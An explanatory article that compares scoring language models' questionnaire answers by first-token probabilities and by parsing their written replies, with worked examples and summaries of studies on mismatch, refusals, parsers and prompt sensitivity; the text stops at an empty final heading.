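# First-token probabilities and generated text as ways of scoring a language model's answers about itself

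## Two ways to score a model's answer to a questionnaire item

A large language model is a program that takes text and computes how likely each possible continuation is. Researchers give these models the questionnaires on personality, values and political opinion that psychologists give to people. Such a questionnaire consists of short statements, called items, such as "I see myself as someone who is talkative", and a scale on which the respondent marks agreement. A trait score is the average of the marks on all the items for that trait.

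A person marks one answer per questionnaire item, but a language model computes probabilities for what might come next and then uses them to write a reply, so researchers can score either the probabilities or the reply. First-token scoring reads the answer from the probabilities of the answer options at the first position of the reply. Text scoring lets the model write its reply and then uses a rule, a classifier or another model to assign that reply to an option. The two methods often give the same score, but when they differ, the choice between them can change the trait that a researcher reports.

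Neither score shows whether a model's answer reflects how it behaves. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, found that models' answers about themselves correlated at only .09 on average with human ratings of the same models' behavior. The discussion below covers the narrower question of how to read the answer correctly.

### One item and its prompt

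One item Contreras wrote for the trait verbosity is "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for." The model rates it on a five-point scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The system message states that no answer is correct or incorrect and instructs the model to reply with a single integer inside a small JSON object (JSON is a structured text format that programs can read). The user's message then gives the statement, asks how well it describes the model's typical behaviour, and lists the five labels.

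Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) worded the task differently in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*. They put a short biography before each item and asked the model to respond in keeping with it. They also varied the instructions and labelled the scale with numbers in some prompts and letters in others.

Agreement with the item above indicates more verbosity, so it is forward-keyed. "I match the length of my response to the complexity of the question" is reverse-keyed because agreement indicates less verbosity. For a reverse-keyed item on a five-point scale, the researcher subtracts the answer from 6, so a 2 becomes a 4. Contreras reversed about half the items to guard against response bias, a tendency to favour one end of the scale or one option label whatever the item says. A model that agrees with everything will then score near the middle of the trait rather than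 at the top.

### Tokens, probabilities and the start of the reply

Language models process text as tokens, which are words, parts of words, digits or punctuation marks. Given all the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and these probabilities sum to one. *The Files are in the Computer* (2024) explains that a separate sampling procedure, not the model itself, picks the next token. The software appends that token to the text and runs the model again, repeating until the reply ends.

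The choosing step, called decoding, can be done in several ways. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, usually after adjusting them with a setting called temperature, T. The adjustment raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that T = 1 leaves the model's distribution unchanged. As T falls towards zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding, and as T grows, the distribution approaches one in which every token is equally likely. Top-k sampling draws only from the k most probable tokens.

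A chat model needs one more piece of machinery. Underneath the conversation it is still continuing a single sequence of tokens, so the software has to mark who is speaking. The chat template does this: it consists of the special tokens and role markers that wrap each message before the model reads it. Templates differ between models, even between models that share the same base. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to a software library for running such models, describes an optional last step in which the template adds the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Without that marker a model may carry on writing the user's message instead of replying to it. For most chat models, then, the "first position of the reply" is the slot directly after this marker, and a researcher who leaves the marker out reads probabilities from a different place. (Some models, Llama among them, have no special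 tokens before the reply, and for these the setting has no effect.)

### First-token scoring, step by step

The researcher runs the model once on the templated prompt and looks up the probabilities of the option tokens, here "1" to "5", at the first position. The sum of these probabilities, called the option mass, is the share of the model's distribution that the score will be based on.

Several tokens can stand for the same option, such as a word with and without a capital letter, so Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Response Generation*, added their probabilities together. Commercial interfaces often return only the 20 most probable tokens, and some options may not be among them. Jian, Mou and colleagues (2026), who used models to simulate survey answers from 59 countries in *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation*, estimated the probabilities of missing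 options. They divided the probability left over from the 20 listed tokens equally among the missing options, and capped each share at the probability of the least likely option on the list. If no option was listed, they gave every option the same probability. On a five-point scale, equal probabilities produce a score of exactly 3, so this neutral answer comes entirely from the procedure.

Some interfaces return no probabilities. Only 7 of the 25 models Contreras tested supplied them, and Kraisingkorn, Pachtrachai and Modecrua could not compute a first-token score for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for the same reason (*Scored vs. Generated Readouts in Behavioral Language Models*, 2026).

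With the probabilities in hand, the researcher rescales them to sum to one, which means dividing each by the option mass. Two summaries are then in use. One takes the most probable option as the answer; Serapio-García and colleagues ranked the options in this way. The other is the expected score, the average of the option values weighted by their rescaled probabilities:

E = Σ k·p(k) / Σ p(k)

Here k runs over the option values and p(k) is the probability of the token for option k before rescaling. The denominator is the option mass. For a reverse-keyed item, the researcher reports 6 − E.

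The main advantage of the expected score is that it responds to small changes in probability that don't change the top option. But it doesn't show the shape of the distribution. A model that puts all its probability on 3 and a model that splits it evenly between 1 and 5 both get a score of 3. Because of the division, neither summary shows the option mass. Probabilities of 0.08 and 0.02 on two options yield the same score as 0.8 and 0.2, though in the first case nine tenths of the distribution lies on tokens that are not options. Readers can't distinguish these two cases if a paper reports E without the option mass.

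Response bias enters at this stage as well. Lin (2026), in *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, had 11 open models rate interviews for symptoms of depression, and scored the ratings by both the most probable option and the expected value. Reversing the answer letters, so that A stood for "nearly every day" instead of "not at all", shifted the share of people flagged as depressed by a median of 21 percentage points, even though the interviews and symptom descriptions stayed the same. The models were rating other people rather than themselves, but the mechanism, a bias towards particular labels, does not depend on whom the item describes.

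### Text scoring, step by step

Text scoring starts from the same templated prompt. The researcher either decodes one reply greedily or samples n replies, usually in separate runs so that no reply can influence another. A parser then matches each reply to an option, and the average over the replies is the item's score. Contreras drew 30 replies for each item and model at temperature 1.

The parser deserves more attention than it tends to get, because two parsers can score the same reply differently. Contreras's parser first looked for the JSON object that the prompt had asked for. If it found none, it took the last whole number in the valid range, because a model may repeat the scale before it answers. It classed replies as refusals when they matched phrases such as "I cannot help with" and contained no usable number, and another language model audited the results. The whole procedure produced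 valid scores for 99.96% of replies. *PsyAgent* (2026), a system for building agents with set personalities, instead took the first standalone digit from 1 to 5 and recorded a 3 if there was none. If a model writes "On a scale from 1 to 5, I would say 4," Contreras's rule gives 4 and *PsyAgent*'s gives 1. Such replies are rare because both designs ask for a bare answer, but a model that stops complying will get very different scores from the two.

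Sampling adds random error to the mean score. The standard error of the mean is the standard deviation of the individual answers divided by the square root of the number of replies. If a model answers 1 in 70% of replies and 3 in the rest, the standard deviation is about 0.92, so the standard error is 0.29 scale points with ten replies and 0.09 with a hundred. Greedy decoding has no sampling error, but it yields only one answer and doesn't show how close the alternatives were in probability.

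### An invented example

In this made-up example, a researcher gives a model a five-point item. The table shows the probabilities of the tokens "1" to "5" at the first position of the model's reply. Most of the remaining probability is on "As" and "I", which begin sentences like "As an AI, I don't have habits in the human sense, but...". The researcher also samples ten replies at temperature 1. All ten happen to begin with words before giving an option, which is 1 in seven replies and 3 in the other three.

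| Option | Probability at the first position | After rescaling | Share of the ten written replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.083 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.167 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.167 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.083 | 0 |
| Total | 0.12 | 1.000 | 1.00 |

The option mass is 0.12. The weighted sum of the option values is 0.01 + 0.12 + 0.06 + 0.08 + 0.05 = 0.32, and dividing by 0.12 gives an expected score of 2.67. The most probable option is 2. The written replies average 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 3 = 1.6, and their most common option is 1. So the first-token score is a little below the middle of the scale, while the text score is near the bottom.

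Both figures are calculated correctly. The 2.67 reflects what the model would answer on the rare occasions when it opens with a digit, and the 1.6 reflects what it answers when it opens with a sentence.

### When the two scores must agree

Suppose that every reply begins with an option token, that this token is the answer, and that the researcher samples at temperature 1. The option mass is then 1. Sampling draws the first token from the same distribution that first-token scoring uses, so in the long run option k appears in a share p(k) of replies. The average written answer approaches the expected score, Σ k·p(k). Any remaining difference is sampling error, which shrinks as n grows.

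The same reasoning shows what happens when only some replies begin with an option. Call the option mass m, and let W be the average answer among the replies that begin with anything else. If a reply that opens with an option token keeps to that option, the long-run text score is

m·E + (1 − m)·W

and it differs from the first-token score by (1 − m)(E − W). The gap closes if the option mass is close to 1, or if the model gives the same average answer whichever way it opens. In the invented example a run of ten replies without a leading digit has a chance of about 28%. Over thousands of replies 12% would open with a digit, and the text score would settle at 0.12 × 2.67 + 0.88 × 1.6 = 1.73, still almost a full point below the first-token score.

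Under near-ideal conditions, the two methods do agree in practice. Jian and colleagues compared first-token probabilities with the answers in 100 sampled replies per prompt at temperature 1, for four open models of seven to nine billion parameters. The mean similarity was 0.980 and the median 0.996, on a measure that reaches 1 for identical distributions. They limit the conclusion to questionnaires with fixed options. For the seven models in Contreras's study that returned probabilities, which include GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2, the expected score and the mean of 30 replies correlated at .999 on average. The JSON format puts a few fixed characters before the digit, so the relevant probabilities are those at the digit's position, not at the start of the reply. A correlation also cannot detect a constant difference between two scores. Even so, .999 would be hard to get if the models' answers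 did not follow the probabilities.

### Where disagreement comes from

Each assumption in that argument can fail, and each failure is a source of disagreement.

The most common problem with first-token scoring is that the answer comes later in the reply. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, pointed to openings such as "Sure", which chat training encourages. For each item, they compared the most probable option token with the option in the written reply. The share of items on which the two differed, called the mismatch rate, exceeded 60% for one of their models, Llama 2 7B. More recent models can put nearly all their first-token probability on a single token. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026), a study of reasoning tasks, found that this share was 99.5% for Gemma4-31B-it and 97.4% for Qwen3.6-27B. If a model did the same on a questionnaire, first-token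 scoring would work almost perfectly if the favoured token were a digit. If it were a word, the option mass could be at most 0.005 for the first model and 0.026 for the second, and the rescaled score would magnify whatever was left.

One remedy is to read the probabilities at the token where the answer appears. In *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025), most replies opened with "Score:" and then a digit, and the score was the average of the possible digits, weighted by their probabilities. In one case, 90% on 3 and 10% on 4 gave 3.1. A second run of the same query gave 82% and 18%, or 3.18, so even this method is not perfectly stable. Researchers can also make the answer come first, either by prefilling (writing the opening words of the model's reply) or by constrained decoding (blocking every token that would break the required format).

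An option token at the first position may also not be an answer. "A" may be a label or the first word of "A difficult question", and "1" may start a numbered list. In such cases, the total probability on the option tokens can be high without reflecting the model's answer.

The two methods also treat refusals differently. If a model declines to rate itself, text scoring has no rating to average, so the researcher has to report a missing answer or substitute one. First-token scoring still produces a number, because some option token always has a little more probability than the others. Wang and colleagues therefore counted refusal as a separate answer, whether the model chose a listed "Refused" option or declined to respond.

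Decoding can also make the two scores differ, even when the reply is only a digit. Suppose a model always answers with one digit, and the digits have the rescaled probabilities from the example. Its expected score is 2.67, but greedy decoding always returns 2. Sampling at temperature 0.5 squares the probabilities before rescaling them, which gives an average answer of 2.30. All three numbers come from the same distribution, so a comparison between a first-token score and a text score should state the temperature.

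Scoring generated text also depends on the parser that assigns each reply to an answer option. Wang and colleagues checked several parsers against hand-labelled replies from the models of the time. Simple string matching assigned 55% of replies correctly, and a classifier they had trained on such replies reached 99%. With string matching, much of an apparent disagreement between probabilities and text would have come from parsing errors.

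Many current models write a reasoning trace, text that works towards an answer before giving one, so the first token they produce is part of the trace. Ahnert and colleagues instead read the probabilities at the first token after the trace, where they depend on what the model wrote in it. Kraisingkorn and colleagues did something similar with a short written rationale in a study of shoppers' behaviour, and the change affected how accurate the predictions were. Reading a probability after reasoning therefore combines the two methods. The score comes from token probabilities, but it may change with each new trace, so it has to be averaged over samples like a text score.

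### The same item, asked again during a dialogue

Contreras asked each item in a fresh conversation so that earlier exchanges could not influence the answer. Studies of change instead put a questionnaire item, called a probe, to the model at a chosen point in a dialogue and repeat it later. They look for drift, a change over the dialogue in the trait, value or identity that the probes are meant to measure. When the probe is repeated, everything said in between comes before the first token of the reply, including the model's own earlier answers and their wording.

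A fixed error does limited harm in such a comparison. Lin likens a rater that scores everyone too high to a bathroom scale with a misplaced zero, which still shows correctly how much weight a person has gained. The trouble starts when the error changes between measurements. Suppose the model in the invented example drops its preamble after a few turns and answers with the digit alone, still choosing 1 in 70% of replies and 3 in 30%. The text score stays at 1.6, but the first-token score falls from 2.67 to 1.6. A researcher who relied on the first-token score would report drift of more than a point, although the answers had not changed. This is a format shift, a change in how the model begins or phrases its answers without a change in the option it gives. Format shifts can also distort text scores. If replies grow longer and a parser that records failures as 3 fails on half of them, the text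 score rises from 1.6 to 2.3 with no change in the model's choices.

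## The case for scoring the generated text

Researchers who prefer text scoring argue that the reason to measure a chat model's opinions or traits is that many people talk to these models and may be influenced by them. Users see the written reply but not the first-token probabilities. If a first-token score places a model at "agree" and the model then writes that it disagrees, the score misdescribes the behaviour users see. Wang and colleagues made this argument in 2024 and advised researchers to inspect the text itself, especially on sensitive subjects, where models may decline to answer.

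The argument matters in practice only if the two scores often disagree. It also depends on the assumptions that researchers can tell which option a reply gives and that a reply to a questionnaire item resembles what users get when they raise the same subject. Experiments have found that the scores often disagree, at least for models from 2023 and early 2024, but the two assumptions have less support.

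### Mismatch and refusal in six chat models

Wang and colleagues gave six chat models 414 questions about public issues from OpinionQA, a dataset based on surveys by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation. The models were Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, two versions of Mistral 7B, and the larger Mixtral 8x7B. Each question had lettered options, including "Refused". Each model answered every question ten times, with the options in a new order each time, so that a preference for one letter would not be mistaken for an opinion. All the models used greedy decoding.

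The researchers also varied the instruction. In the mildest version, they asked the model to select one of the listed options. In a stricter one, they added that it should give only a single letter, and in the strictest, they told it to start its answer with a single letter. In another version, they kept the mild wording and added a dummy question with options called "Option 1", "Option 2" and "Option 3", followed by "Answer: C".

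Among the Llama 2 models, the mismatch rate fell with size, from 66.2% at 7 billion parameters to 13.3% at 70 billion. The Mistral family generally had lower rates. Stricter instructions lowered the rate for five of the six models, but even telling a model to begin with a letter did not make the two scores agree.

Refusals explain part of the mismatch between first-token scores and generated answers. Llama 2 7B refused 51.4% of the questions, while the 70B version refused fewer than 10%. Earlier work on the same collection of questions had left "Refused" out of the first-token score and reported few refusals. But in a considerable share of the mismatches, the model gave an opinion in its reply and its most probable option token corresponded to a different one.

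The dummy example shows that a first-token score can have little to do with the question. With the example in the prompt, Llama 2 70B's top option token was "C" about 85% of the time, compared with 32.1% under the strictest instruction. The options were shuffled, so "C" had no fixed meaning, and the model was probably copying the letter from the example. Its written replies were spread more evenly over the options, but the example affected them too. When the researchers changed the example to "Answer: A/B/C", both the first-token choices and the written replies shifted from "C" towards "A" and "B".

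The ten orders also showed how consistent each score was, as measured by entropy. Entropy is zero if a model gives the same answer in every order and rises as its answers spread over more options. Under the mildest instruction, Llama 2 7B had an entropy of 1.19 by first-token scoring and 0.41 by text scoring. Text scoring was more consistent for five of the six models. The exception was Mixtral, with 0.52 by first-token scoring and 0.68 by text scoring.

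Some of the Llama 2 result may come from refusals. A model that declines a question in all ten orders is perfectly consistent, but it has not expressed a stable opinion. Llama 2 70B refused much less often, so refusals affect its comparison less. Its gap was much smaller, 0.62 against 0.43.

### Knowledge questions as an outside check

Opinion questions have no correct answers, so when the two scores disagree, we can't tell which one has lost information. Exam questions do have correct answers, so they can show which one has. *Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compared the scores on MMLU, a test that covers 57 subjects and has four options per question. The last two columns of the table give the entropy of the answers when the researchers shuffled the options.

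| Model | Mismatch rate | Correct, first-token | Correct, text | Entropy, first-token | Entropy, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 56.8% | 30.2% | 50.8% | 0.87 | 0.56 |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 34.9% | 43.1% | 1.04 | 0.68 |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 40.2% | 47.6% | 0.96 | 0.62 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.2% | 53.6% | 0.52 | 0.52 |

Gemma 7B did little better under first-token scoring than the 25% expected from guessing, but its written answers were right half the time. The model could evidently answer many of these questions, and first-token scoring did not show this. The difference in accuracy between the two methods shrinks as the mismatch rate falls, and it almost disappears for Mistral 7B, which usually began its answers with the option letter.

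Typos and swapped words in the question also disturbed the first-token answers more than the written ones, except for Mistral. Adding three options ("No correct answer", "Refuse" and "I do not know") changed the first-token answer on up to nearly 70% of questions for the Llama 2 and Gemma models, far more often than the written answer. For Mistral, both changed on about a quarter of the questions.

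Two corrections to first-token scoring failed to close the gap. Llama 2 begins its replies with a space token and Gemma usually begins with "Answer:", so the researchers read the probabilities one token later for Llama 2 and two tokens later for Gemma. This made the answers only slightly more robust. They also applied PriDe, a method that estimates a model's preference for particular option labels and removes it from the probabilities. For the two models with mismatch rates above 50%, the written answers still showed less label bias than the corrected scores. (Stronger remedies exist, such as prefilling the reply or restricting the vocabulary to the options, both of which Ahnert and colleagues describe.)

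Refusals distort robustness measures here too. Llama 2 7B refused all 895 questions on moral scenarios, so its text got a perfect score for freedom from label bias in that subject. A researcher who saw only that score would have mistaken the refusals for an ideal result.

The models in both experiments are old, and exam questions differ from personality items, but the link with the mismatch rate should carry over. Text scoring has a clear advantage when a model seldom opens with its answer, and little or none when it usually does. In the more recent comparisons by Jian and colleagues and by Contreras, which used strict answer formats, the two scores were nearly the same. *Look at the Text* recommends reading the text whenever the mismatch rate is unknown. This is sound advice for any new model, and following it takes little work, since a researcher can estimate the rate from a small sample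 of replies.

Scoring the generated text requires a model that answers when asked. *From Retrieval to Weights* (2026), which studies small models trained further on individual people's writing, cites both of these papers when discussing how to score answers. But its training method does not produce models that follow instructions, so the researchers scored the likelihood of each option's wording instead.

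### Forced choices and the opinions users read

The appeal to users has an awkward consequence for questionnaires. People rarely present a chatbot with a statement and four options, so even the written answer to an item may be a poor guide to what they read in ordinary use. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, pressed this objection. (Röttger is also an author of both papers led by Wang.)

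Röttger and colleagues used the Political Compass Test as their case study. It has 62 propositions and four answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. Of 12 earlier studies that had given the test to language models, 10 used prompts designed to make the model pick an answer. Röttger and colleagues first gave ten models the propositions and the four options without such a prompt, and counted a reply as valid if it chose exactly one option. One version of Mistral 7B had the highest share of valid replies, at 75.8%. Llama 2 7B's share was 6.5%, and three of the four GPT models never gave a valid reply.

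The invalid replies had plenty of content, most of which doesn't fit a questionnaire's answer options. The researchers read 100 of these replies and found that 95 stressed the model's inability to hold an opinion. Only 6 were outright refusals, while 63 gave arguments for both sides and 22 argued for one.

The next four prompts were increasingly forceful, ranging from "Only answer with the label" to a claim that the user would otherwise lose their job and their grandmother would die. The GPT-3.5 models gave valid answers at least 80.6% of the time, while the GPT-4 models almost never did. The Llama 2 models followed the plain instructions but not the prompts that mentioned harmful consequences. The share of items with a usable text score therefore depended on the model and on how forceful the prompt was.

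Röttger and colleagues tested whether the format changed the opinion itself by having Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5 take a clear stance on each proposition in a longer piece of writing, such as a blog post. GPT-4 then classified each piece as agreeing, disagreeing or neither, and its labels matched human ones at least 99% of the time. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 of the 62 propositions in the multiple-choice format but mostly disagreed with them in the longer pieces. Mistral 7B did the same on 23, and neither model shifted in the opposite direction on any proposition.

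That one-sidedness suggests a response bias in addition to any change of opinion. If a model tends to agree with a questionnaire's statements, or to disagree whenever it has to argue at length, the reversals will all run in one direction regardless of the propositions' content. Röttger and colleagues noticed a general tendency to disagree in the longer pieces. A personality questionnaire that balances forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items would cancel some of this bias in the trait score, but the answers to single items would still depend on the format.

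Both sides of this comparison used generated text, so it gives no reason to prefer text scoring to first-token scoring, but it does limit what we can conclude from a text score. Small changes in the prompt's wording limit this further. GPT-3.5 agreed that "sex outside marriage is usually immoral" when the prompt asked for its "thoughts" and disagreed when the prompt asked for its "view". Across ten paraphrases, GPT-3.5 contradicted itself on 23 of the 62 propositions and Mistral on 14. When the models wrote longer answers, these counts fell to 13 and 10 respectively. Wright, Arora and colleagues analysed 156,000 replies to these propositions in *LLM Tropes* because the stance a model states can vary greatly with the prompt.

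*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends forced choice as a consistent and manageable way to compare models on a large scale, though it concedes that the Political Compass Test misses the richness of open-ended argument. It also cites evidence that models' political leanings point the same way across different questionnaires. The study limits its conclusions to positions on the test, which fits the advice of Röttger and colleagues to make local rather than global claims. A forced answer may be good enough for comparing models under identical conditions, but it is weak evidence about what a model will write in someone's blog post.

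### Assigning replies to options

Scoring the generated text means interpreting each reply instead of reading a probability, and parsers vary widely in how accurately they do this. Wang and colleagues tested several on a held-out share of 2,070 hand-labelled replies. String matching classified 55% correctly. Mistral 7B classified 35% correctly without any examples and 72% with four. After fine-tuning (further training) on 1,000 labelled replies, the same model reached 99%, and 80 labelled replies were enough to reach 96%.

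The errors also vary between models. String matching, which here meant searching for option letters, was right for 72% of the replies from Llama 2 13B but only 25% of those from Llama 2 7B. The parser probably did worse on Llama 2 7B because that model refused most often, and refusals usually contain no option letter. With this parser, an apparent difference in opinion between the two models would partly reflect how often each one refused.

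Stroligo, Shamray and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Classifiers for Mapping Generative LLM Responses to Answer Options*, found the opposite ranking. A simple matching rule did better than four designs of fine-tuned classifier on every set of replies they tested. The replies came from models including Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, which answered a psychological questionnaire and two knowledge tests. The rule assigned 96% of the questionnaire replies correctly, compared with 90% for the best classifier. On the knowledge tests, the rule assigned 90% and 74% correctly.

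Differences between the parsers help reconcile the two results. Stroligo and colleagues' rule does more than search for a letter. It splits an option such as "3. sometimes" into its number and its words, checks the reply for each part, and picks the option with the most matches. If no option matches, or two tie, it records that the reply gave no answer. Their classifiers were also much weaker than the one Wang and colleagues trained. They had at most 125 million parameters, compared with 7 billion, and learned mainly from artificial, template-based replies, whereas the earlier classifier learned from real replies by the models under study. Neither kind of parser is better in general, and a good score on one set of replies doesn't guarantee a good score on another.

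The rule's accuracy also depended on the length and clarity of the replies. Gemini 3 Pro's replies to the psychological questionnaire averaged about 6 tokens, and the rule was correct for every one. On the harder knowledge test, where the prompt didn't specify a format, Gemini's replies averaged 86 tokens and the rule's accuracy fell to 74%. Zephyr 7B, an older and smaller model, wrote long replies even to the questionnaire, and the rule was correct for 81% of them.

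Even the correct labels are partly a matter of convention. Stroligo and colleagues' annotators treated "seldom" as a match for "never or seldom", but recorded no answer for "4. very often" because "very often" belonged to option 5. The researchers point out that a reply of "(3)", where the option reads "3. sometimes", could reasonably be labelled a match or no answer. They also discarded replies on which annotators disagreed, so accuracy on the full set would probably be lower. A study that uses text scoring should therefore publish its parsing rules and check them by hand against a sample of replies from each model it tests.

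### Refusals and other non-answers as data

A reply that fits no option can still be analysed as data. Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, analysed such replies alongside the ordinary scores. They gave nine models seven questionnaires with 157 items in total, five times in Chinese and five times in English, and sent each item as a separate request. If a reply did not yield a valid option, they sent the item again, and they recorded a non-answer after five failed attempts.

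Non-answers made up 13.32% of the results. DeepSeek V3.2 had the highest rate, 37.81%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite the lowest, 1.94%. Every model gave more non-answers in English than in Chinese. Non-answers were concentrated in certain traits, with rates of 35.56% and 24.89% on the two extraversion scales and 27.44% on emotional stability, but below 3.4% on items about dominance or moral disengagement. Models apparently answer items that involve judging a principle more readily than items that presuppose a social or emotional life.

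The pattern of unanswered items was regular enough that a classifier given nothing else could identify the model 67% to 78% of the time, compared with 11% by guessing. With the actual answers, its accuracy was 81% to 83%. First-token scoring always yields a number, so it would have hidden this pattern unless the researchers had also offered and scored a refusal option.

Non-answers also affect the trait scores. Shao and colleagues averaged the remaining valid answers for each trait, so two models' extraversion scores could be based on different items. If a model skips the items that fit it least, the average of the rest will be misleading. Reporting the non-answer rate next to each trait score at least makes the problem visible.

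The meaning of a non-answer is less certain. Shao and colleagues put refusals, statements that an item does not apply to an AI, empty replies and unreadable output in one category. They also capped replies at 32 tokens, which could cut off a wordy reply before it reached its answer. Repeated attempts, by contrast, reduce the number of recorded non-answers. If a model declines an item half the time, independently on each attempt, it will decline five times in a row in only about 3% of cases, so the item will nearly always be recorded as answered. The outcome of the first attempt is therefore more informative for a study of refusals.

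### What a single greedy reply hides

Both papers led by Wang used greedy decoding, so each version of a question got only one reply. A greedy reply shows only the most probable choice, so it can miss a large change in the probabilities or exaggerate a small one. Suppose a model always answers with a bare digit, either 3 or 4. If its probability for 4 falls from 0.95 to 0.55, the greedy answer is still 4. If that probability instead falls from 0.51 to 0.49, the greedy answer drops from 4 to 3, although the probability has changed by only 0.02.

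Wang and colleagues also found that raising the temperature lowered the mismatch and refusal rates and made the answers less consistent. Their main reported rates apply to greedy decoding, while users of chat products often receive sampled replies.

Sampling many replies, the obvious remedy, may reveal less than one would hope with current training methods. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) had GPT-4o answer opinion items as various survey respondents, 50 times for each respondent-item pair, at temperature 1. All 50 answers were identical in 57% of the pairs. GPT-4o was answering for invented people, so the share could differ for a model describing itself.

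A model that gives identical replies to one prompt could still change its answer when the wording or the order of the options changes. Jang and colleagues also varied the order of the options, the phrasing of the question and the place of the respondent's description in the prompt. Across 20 items, these changes raised the entropy of the answers by 0.417, compared with 0.003 for changes to spacing and punctuation. Resampling a fixed prompt does not detect this instability, so a text score needs several wordings and orders as well as several samples.

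Sampling also measures small probabilities imprecisely. An option with a probability of 0.98 has a better than one in three chance of being chosen in all 50 replies, so 50 identical answers can't show whether an option's probability is 0.98 or 0.9999.

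## The case for scoring token probabilities

The main argument for scoring probabilities is that a first-token score distinguishes those two cases in one run of the model, while text scoring would need hundreds of replies. A researcher who records only a written answer discards the rest of the model's probability distribution.

Scoring token probabilities saves the most runs when the change in a model's answers is small. In the earlier example with ones and threes, the answers have a standard deviation of 0.92. If the model's average answer moves by 0.1 scale points, a researcher needs about 670 replies before the change and 670 after it for the difference between the two sample means to reach twice its standard error. Reading the probabilities takes one run before and one after, though hosted models vary slightly between identical queries. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal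 Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026), which uses token probabilities to classify statements on ordered scales, points out that researchers lose this efficiency if they estimate the probabilities by repeated sampling.

Token probabilities may also carry information that a model's statements lack. *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* describes a study by Gu and colleagues (2024) in which models answered health questions and stated how likely each answer was to be correct. The token probabilities were more accurate than the stated ones, especially for the smaller models.

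Token probabilities can be precise and still measure the wrong thing. Two studies of what models know about language make the stronger claim that probabilities are the better measure, but neither study compares the answer options of a questionnaire.

### Measuring a judgement and asking for one

In *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, Hu and Levy (2023) compared two ways of measuring what a model knows about English. Direct measurement gives the model the start of a sentence, such as "The keys to the cabinet", and compares the probabilities of "are" and "is" as the next word. Metalinguistic prompting puts the same words inside a question about which word is most likely to come next, and compares the same two probabilities. The two methods would give identical results for a model that could report its own predictions perfectly, but a model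 may not be able to do that.

Hu and Levy tested three Flan-T5 models with up to 3 billion parameters and three GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models. The models had to predict the last word of a sentence, choose the more plausible of two last words, judge whether a sentence was good English, and pick the better of two sentences. For each task, Hu and Levy compared direct measurement of token probabilities with three kinds of prompt. The direct measurement nearly always did best, though exceptions included the smallest Flan-T5 on word prediction. The correlation between direct and prompted results tended to fall as the task and the prompt moved further from plain word prediction.

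Hu and Levy conclude that a wrong answer to a metalinguistic prompt does not prove that the model lacks the knowledge. They relate this to the distinction in linguistics between competence, what a speaker knows, and performance, what the speaker does on a particular occasion.

Hu and Levy's experiments don't seem to support first-token scoring over text scoring, although their paper's title suggests that they do. When the prompt asked whether a sentence was good English, they compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". When it asked which of two sentences was better, they compared the probabilities of "1" and "2". First-token scoring uses the same quantity, the probabilities of the option tokens, to score a questionnaire item. In their experiments, this questionnaire-like method did worse than measuring the probability of the sentence itself, without asking the model anything.

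Their result therefore gives no reason to prefer the probability of "4" to a written "4". If the result carries over from grammar to personality, it is a reason to be cautious about both, since both are self-reports.

Hu and Levy still recommend prompting for open-ended responses and for questions that would be hard to turn into a comparison of probabilities. Many personality items probably fall into the second group, because no single pair of sentences would show whether a model is talkative. Hu and Levy also didn't test chat models or include worked examples in their prompts, so the gap may be smaller under other conditions.

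### How robust sentence probabilities are

Kauf, Lenci and colleagues (2024) made a similar comparison in *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility*, using three newer models with 7 billion parameters each (Mistral, Falcon and MPT). They tested a base version of each model, which has only learned to continue text, and an instruction-tuned version, which has been trained further to follow requests. They used sentence pairs such as "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny", and a model got a pair right if it scored the more plausible sentence higher.

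The direct score was the sentence's log-probability, the sum of the logarithms of its tokens' probabilities. Four other scores came from prompting the models for a judgement, in one case on a scale from 1 to 7. Across the six models, the direct score was right 71% to 82% of the time on the hardest pairs, in which two people swap roles, and 91% to 97% of the time on the two easier sets. Falcon and MPT did no better than chance with any of the prompts.

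The results for Mistral were less one-sided. On the hardest pairs, its instruction-tuned version reached 84% when it had to choose between two numbered sentences, compared with 73% for its sentence probabilities. On yes-or-no questions about single sentences, it scored 50%, which is chance. The seven-point scale, the format closest to a personality item, gave 61%. A good prompt can beat sentence probabilities, but Kauf and colleagues found that a prompt that works for one model may fail for another.

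The robustness they report applies to the probabilities of whole sentences and may not extend to those of answer options, which depend on the same prompts that proved fragile. Instruction tuning also lowered the direct score's accuracy in some cases, such as from 82% to 73% for Mistral on the hardest pairs. The models date from 2023, and Kauf and colleagues expected that larger ones might do better. Such comparisons remain uncommon, and *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* lists the lack of one as a notable gap in its own work.

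### Scoring personality items from option probabilities

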